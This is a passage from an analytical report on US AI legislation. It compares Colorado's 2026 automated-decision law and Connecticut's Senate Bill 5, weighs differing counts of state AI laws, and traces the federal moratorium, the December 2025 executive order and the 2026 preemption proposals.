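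The enacted text supports her on the wording, though the gain may be small. The 2024 Act already covered the cost and terms of a service. The 2026 Act's pricing clause applies when worse terms are likely to limit, delay, deny or fundamentally alter a person's access. It would clearly cover software that charged one tenant a deposit she couldn't afford, but probably not a surcharge of a few dollars a month.

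She also counted fewer exemptions. The bill dropped those for AI-enabled video games and public-interest research, along with the general exemption for systems approved under federal standards, but added some for advertising, summarising tools and routine academic administration. EPIC, however, complained that many of the most likely users of these tools were exempt. Both can be right, because a few exemptions may cover many decisions. Health care is on the list of covered subjects, but the 2026 Act exempts providers and insurers covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA from almost everything except general notices and some disclosures about financial assistance. The 2024 Act had exempted only some of their recommendations. A hospital that ranks applicants for nursing jobs is still covered, because the exemption does not extend to employment.

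Rice's third point was that companies had lost safe harbours. The bill removed the presumption of reasonable care, the affirmative defence for companies that fixed their own violations, and the exemption for small deployers. The first and third losses matter less than they appear to, because a presumption of reasonable care is useless without a duty of care, and small deployers had been excused mainly from paperwork that the new law requires of nobody. Losing the affirmative defence matters more. Companies instead get 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, but he need not offer this for knowing or repeated violations, and the provision expires in 2030.

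The liability rules are new. If the applicant sues for discrimination under state law, the court must divide fault between the vendor and the employer. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor had intended, marketed or otherwise provided for. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that this favours developers whose customers misuse a product. Neither the vendor nor the employer can generally use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, so an employer cannot simply rely on a vendor's promise to cover any damages.

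Rice's chart predates the signature, and three of its entries do not match the enacted law.

- **Legal services.** The chart lists them among the covered subjects. The Act has seven subjects and legal services are not among them. They were also missing from the list in Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, so FPF may have carried them over from the 2024 Act by mistake.
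- **Employment.** Rice thought the bill appeared to cover "solely hiring decisions", because it referred to employment that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship". But the Act counts employees as consumers and includes decisions about pay. The phrase more likely excludes independent contractors. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips, in Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, took the subject to include promotion, pay and discipline.
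- **Rulemaking.** The chart limits the attorney general to three topics. The Act requires rules on two of them, disclosures after an adverse outcome and consumer rights, but it also lets him adopt any others needed "to implement and clarify" the law.

The chart also repeats two mistakes about the 2024 Act from FPF's earlier cheat sheet, the 45-day deadline and the 50-employee limit. A company preparing for 2027 would do better to start from the statute than from the chart.

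### The rules still to come

Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August 2026. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists a public hearing on 26 October and final rules due before 1 January 2027. The office had apparently not adopted the rules by early December.

According to Fisher Phillips, the August draft went well beyond the statute by specifying what an employer must tell a rejected applicant, who may carry out a human review and which records to keep. That could restore some of the detail applicants lost when legislators dropped the requirement to give the principal reasons for a rejection.

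Business groups used the hearing to ask for more time. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked that obligations begin at least twelve months after the final rules are published. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw correctly replied that this promise does not bind the office later, and he argued that companies cannot plan around undefined terms. He also wanted a narrower presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups raised possible conflicts with existing laws. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

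The case for a year's delay is weaker while the court's stay lasts, because the attorney general can't penalise early mistakes during that time. A bigger concern is whether he will have enough staff to enforce the law once the stay ends, since no one else can enforce its notice and review duties. The 2026 Act gives his department $46,190 for its first budget year, on the assumption that the work needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

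### Connecticut's route from Senate Bill 2 to Senate Bill 5

Connecticut never passed the broad bill that Colorado had copied. After Senate Bill 2 died in the House in 2024, its supporters introduced a narrower version in 2025 under the same number. The Senate passed it, but the bill failed after Governor Lamont again threatened a veto. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, he was concerned that the bill could hamper innovation.

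In 2026 Lamont signed Senate Bill 5, which has 39 sections and no general framework for high-risk AI. FPF described it as a set of targeted obligations stitched together, and picked out five areas. Companion chatbots must have safety protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users that the chatbot is not human, every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. On social media, minors will need a parent's consent to use personalised feeds. Large providers of generative AI must attach data showing that content is AI-generated. FPF grouped together protections for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, disclosure of AI-related mass layoffs and planning for a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing AI under lighter rules.

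The remaining area, employment, is the only part of the earlier bills' central concern that Senate Bill 5 keeps. The bill covers tools used in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, but leaves out housing, lending and the other subjects in Colorado's law. It applies to a tool if the tool "meaningfully alters" the outcome. FPF observed that this test is narrower than the 2024 Act's, and it is close to the one Colorado now uses.

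If the bookkeeper applied for a job in Connecticut, the employer would have to tell her the tool's trade name, its purpose, the categories and sources of data, and how the tool would assess that data. According to FPF, these notice duties start in October 2027. In Colorado she would get some of this information only after a rejection, and only if she asked. But FPF mentions no right under the Connecticut law to get an explanation afterwards, correct her data or have a person reconsider the decision, so she could do less about the result than in Colorado.

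Neither state now requires employers to test for bias, though Connecticut gives them a reason to. Senate Bill 5 amends the state's human rights law so that using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim, but a court or the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. FPF concluded that companies were "strongly encouraged" to test. I would put it less strongly, because although a good result may help an employer in court, an employer that finds a problem and doesn't fix it has created evidence against itself, and one that expects a bad result may prefer not to test.

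## State patchwork or federal preemption

Published counts of state AI laws passed in 2025 range from 20 to 150. Supporters of federal preemption tend to cite the far larger number of bills introduced, while opponents cite the number of laws that put duties on companies.

### How many laws there are

FPF's count is the lowest, at 210 bills in 42 states. For their October 2025 report, Gluck and colleagues tracked bills that could affect private companies building or using AI. They left out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections, housing, agriculture and public education, which are less likely to bind those companies. They kept bills on government agencies' use of AI if the rules would probably affect vendors.

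They sorted the bills into four groups:

- **Use- or context-specific** bills regulate AI in a setting such as hiring or health care.
- **Technology-specific** bills regulate a type of system, such as chatbots or frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose systems).
- **Liability and accountability** bills settle who answers for harm, or create legal defences and sandboxes.
- **Government use and strategy** bills deal with public agencies, task forces and investment.

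Use-specific bills were the most common type of bill with duties for industry, making up about 42% of the total, but only 15% of them passed. By comparison, 24% of technology-specific bills and 26% of liability bills passed.

FPF counted 20 of 210 bills, or about 9%, as "enrolled or enacted". An enrolled bill has passed both chambers but may still lack the governor's signature. When the report came out, governors had signed only 11 of the 20, while eight California bills and one from New York were awaiting signature. The percentage is too low because the 20 exclude bills solely about government, while the 210 include them. In their supplement, Gluck and colleagues put the share of bills with duties for industry at 76%, or about 160 bills, of which one in eight passed.

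Other trackers had a broader scope. The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, counted AI-related bills up to late October. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), from a firm that tracks legislation for clients, covered the period up to 21 November and also included study committees, budget items, facial recognition and driverless cars.

| 2025 count | Bills introduced | Bills passed |
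|---|---|---|
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 20, of which 11 signed |
| Transparency Coalition | nearly 600 | 73, in 27 states |
| MultiState | 1,136 | 136, of which 26 bind private developers or deployers |

MultiState later raised its total to 144 laws, out of 1,208 bills, in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. The figure of 150 comes from a Stanford University report cited in Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026).

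Most of MultiState's 136 laws impose no requirements on AI companies. Sixty-five deal with deepfakes, mainly by punishing people who make or spread them, and 19 apply only to public bodies. The Institute for Family Studies, a family policy think tank, also uses the figure of 136, but Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, credits it to MultiState. Hayden counts 276 laws from 2023 to 2025, of which only 33, in 12 states, contain rules specific to developers or deployers. The figure of 33 looks too low, because the 26 laws on MultiState's list come from 13 states in 2025 alone, and Hayden separately counts 69 consumer protection laws in 28 states.

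Even the two narrow lists, FPF's 20 bills and MultiState's 26 laws, share only twelve entries. FPF's list lacks a New York law against landlords using shared pricing software, presumably because FPF left out housing. It also lacks laws in Maryland and Nebraska that stop health insurers from letting software alone deny care, and FPF's stated exclusions don't explain why. MultiState's list lacks Connecticut's 2025 amendment to its privacy law, even though the amendment requires impact assessments of automated decisions and is one of the laws passed in 2025 that most resemble Colorado's 2024 Act. Three California bills that FPF counted, including one on automated decisions about workers, are also missing from MultiState's later list, so they had probably not become law.

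So an AI company probably had to read a few dozen state laws closely in 2025, rather than a thousand. But the number of laws is a poor measure of the burden, because the 2024 Act alone would have required more of an employer than dozens of deepfake statutes.

### What the newer laws require

No state passed a new stand-alone law like Colorado's in 2025. Gluck and colleagues found that high-risk and automated-decision bills made up 11% of those they tracked, and that only five got beyond one chamber. The most common safeguard in the laws that passed was a notice telling people they were dealing with AI. Few laws required impact assessments or risk programs. Utah made a governance policy optional for suppliers of mental health chatbots, but gave those that keep one a legal defence. FPF compared the new notices with privacy notices, which advocates have long criticised for leaving the work to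 consumers. Colorado and Connecticut both passed narrower laws in 2026, which fits the trend.

FPF also called Colorado's definitions "quietly influential". The best example is Montana's law on critical infrastructure, which uses Colorado's substantial-factor test to decide which AI systems it covers. Utah's version is looser and limits its disclosure requirement to "high-risk" conversations about matters such as medical or legal services. Some of the other state rules FPF discussed predate the Colorado law and grew out of privacy statutes, so not every resemblance shows influence. Colorado has since dropped the high-risk category and the substantial-factor test, though Montana's law still uses the test.

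Legislators turned heavily to chatbots in 2026. By June they had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills of all kinds, according to Goodwin. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), by Gluck and Rafal Fryc, lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and describes the result as an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape". Chatbots made up less than 4% of FPF's 2025 tally.

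Fragmented rules do not always conflict, though. New York requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. For minors, California requires reminders every three hours, and Connecticut's new law requires them every hour. A company could satisfy all three states' rules by giving an opening notice, then reminding minors every hour and adults every three hours.

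Gluck and colleagues found that states define chatbots less consistently than they define any other kind of AI. Maine's definition covers any software that simulates human conversation, while New York's definition of an AI companion also refers to remembering past conversations and asking unprompted questions about emotions. In each state, a company has to work out whether the law covers its product before it can look up its duties.

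### Polonetsky's argument for coordination

Polonetsky argued for coordination in the February 2025 statement on the Future of Privacy Forum's website that withdrew FPF from the working group. He wrote that the group had given lawmakers a place to find common ground, "mitigating a potential patchwork of conflicting and discordant AI laws". He argued that such laws would confuse consumers and be hard to comply with, and that coordination was particularly important while there was no federal standard. He accepted that lawmakers might still choose different paths.

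Polonetsky was describing what states could do in the meantime. Someone could accept all of it and either favour or oppose federal preemption. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the moratorium, the December 2025 executive order or the federal bills of 2026, so his position on them is unknown.

FPF's institutional comments don't settle the matter either. In March 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum (2025) welcomed the Trump administration's plan for a national AI strategy, but a national strategy doesn't have to displace state law.

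### The moratorium

Two months later, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the budget bill. Under the ban, as quoted by National Law Review, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation" regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 29 to 24 on 14 May 2025, and the full House narrowly passed it on 22 May.

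The moratorium exempted requirements under federal law and general laws that did not single out AI. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* described it as express preemption, because Congress would have stated outright which state laws could not operate. The moratorium would have blocked the 2024 Act's notice, explanation and appeal rights for the bookkeeping applicant in the earlier example, but she could still have sued under Colorado's ordinary employment discrimination law.

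The Alliance for the Future (2025), which urged the Senate to keep the provision, relied on that distinction. It argued that the country could have a consistent framework for innovation while existing, technology-neutral laws continued to protect consumers. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the moratorium would have barred enforcement of most state AI laws without a federal replacement. Technology-neutral laws also leave gaps. For example, discrimination law lets the applicant challenge a biased ranking, but it does not necessarily require anyone to tell her that software ranked her.

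On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium provision. Accounts differ on the moratorium's length by then; CalPrivacy (2025), California's privacy regulator, gives five years rather than ten. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) read the vote as a clear rejection of the moratorium but also saw persistent pressure to centralise authority. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) recounts that by November, Republican leaders in the House were considering another attempt through the annual defence bill. President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" that month. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill too.

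### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard — not 50 discordant State ones". The order does not itself preempt state laws, as Alston & Bird's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Aiming to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025) explained. Those laws remain binding unless Congress or a court displaces them.

The order instead puts pressure on states. According to Sidley (2025), it directs the Justice Department to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and ties some federal broadband money to whether a state's policies fit federal ones. JD Supra's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* noted that it also tells the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law might already override state rules on AI outputs. Ropes & Gray's *Trump Attempts to Preempt State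 AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025) described these steps as a first stage, with legislation as the second.

Under the order, that legislation would spare state laws on child safety, computing and data centre infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI, and other areas could be added (Goodwin, 2025). The listed areas do not include hiring or lending. Many of the chatbot bills that states took up in 2026 are at least partly about children, so a federal law with these exemptions might leave much of the newest state legislation untouched.

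Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) predicted that the order would have little practical effect in the short and medium term, and advised companies to expect states to keep passing and enforcing AI laws. The 2026 bills suggest it was mostly right about legislation. It was less accurate about enforcement in Colorado because of the agreed pause in xAI's lawsuit, which did not settle whether federal law overrides state AI laws.

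### Federal proposals in 2026

The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. David Sacks, then the administration's AI adviser, defended it by saying that fifty states were "going in fifty different directions" and citing 1,200 state bills. Hayden pointed to the much smaller number of enacted laws and argued that they showed a consensus on transparency, safety and accountability. Hayden's point about the number of bills is fair, but the claim of consensus is less convincing, since two states can share a concern about chatbots and still define them differently.

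In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) called the Great American AI Act. The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

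This proposal is much narrower than the moratorium. It most clearly targets laws like California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks. An employer's duty to notify a job applicant would probably survive, because it concerns the use of a tool. It is less clear whether the proposal would preempt Colorado's requirement that vendors document their training data.

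Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft, too, would override state AI laws. By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals, and the debate had moved on to a three-year preemption clause in the proposed Frontier AI Act.

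After the November elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought the new Congress could produce a federal standard. The Washington Legal Foundation had already argued in June that preemption would need votes from both parties. A bill that offers Democrats federal duties they want in exchange for some preemption now looks more likely than a bare ban on state laws.

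### Can states solve the problem themselves?

The case for preemption is strongest where companies cannot easily vary a product by state. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state's training rules may in practice apply nationwide. California's and New York's frontier bills already differ in which developers they cover. Both use the same computing-power threshold, but Gluck and colleagues noted that California's adds a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, while New York's adds one of $100 million in computing costs. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah who opposes broad preemption, accepts that catastrophic risks that cross state lines are a federal matter.

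Fiefia was speaking at a debate on 1 December 2026, reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued industry's case. He said that differing rules burden small businesses most, and that some may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. As an example of conflicting rules, he said that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data they could use to do it. Companies can follow the strictest rule on chatbot reminders, but that approach does not resolve this conflict.

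Fiefia answered that states acted because Congress had not, and that they can test approaches for Congress to build on. He objected to the Frontier AI Act's preemption clause because "three years is a lifetime in AI". This three-year limit on the states would matter more if the federal duties were weak or a federal regulator could not revise them quickly.

At the same debate, Alan Butler of EPIC proposed a middle course in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and ordinary conflict preemption would override state rules only where they contradicted federal law. EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026), so its support for a national law depends heavily on what the law contains. Butler's plan would protect consumers well, but it would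 not give companies the single rulebook that Schruers wants, because states could still add requirements. The Carnegie Endowment was more cautious in 2025, saying that universal preemption was probably unnecessary for now and that Congress could begin with national security and perhaps transparency.

State officials have used Polonetsky's point about coordination to argue against preemption. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) and other state privacy enforcers wrote to Senate leaders on 23 June 2025 to oppose the moratorium. According to Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025), they argued that worries about a patchwork were overstated because states regularly work together and build on one another's laws.

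Gluck and colleagues found that most states base their definition of AI on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and that Texas copied it word for word. Definitions of generative AI are also similar from state to state. Senator Maroney had wanted shared definitions from the working group from the start.

The group's own record is less encouraging. Maroney and Rodriguez shared a draft in 2024, but neither of their states has that law today, and the two states passed different laws in 2026. A company that sells hiring software in both states can comply with both laws, at some cost. Coordination has so far done more to align bills than enacted laws, since legislators who agree on a text cannot bind their colleagues, their governors or the next session.
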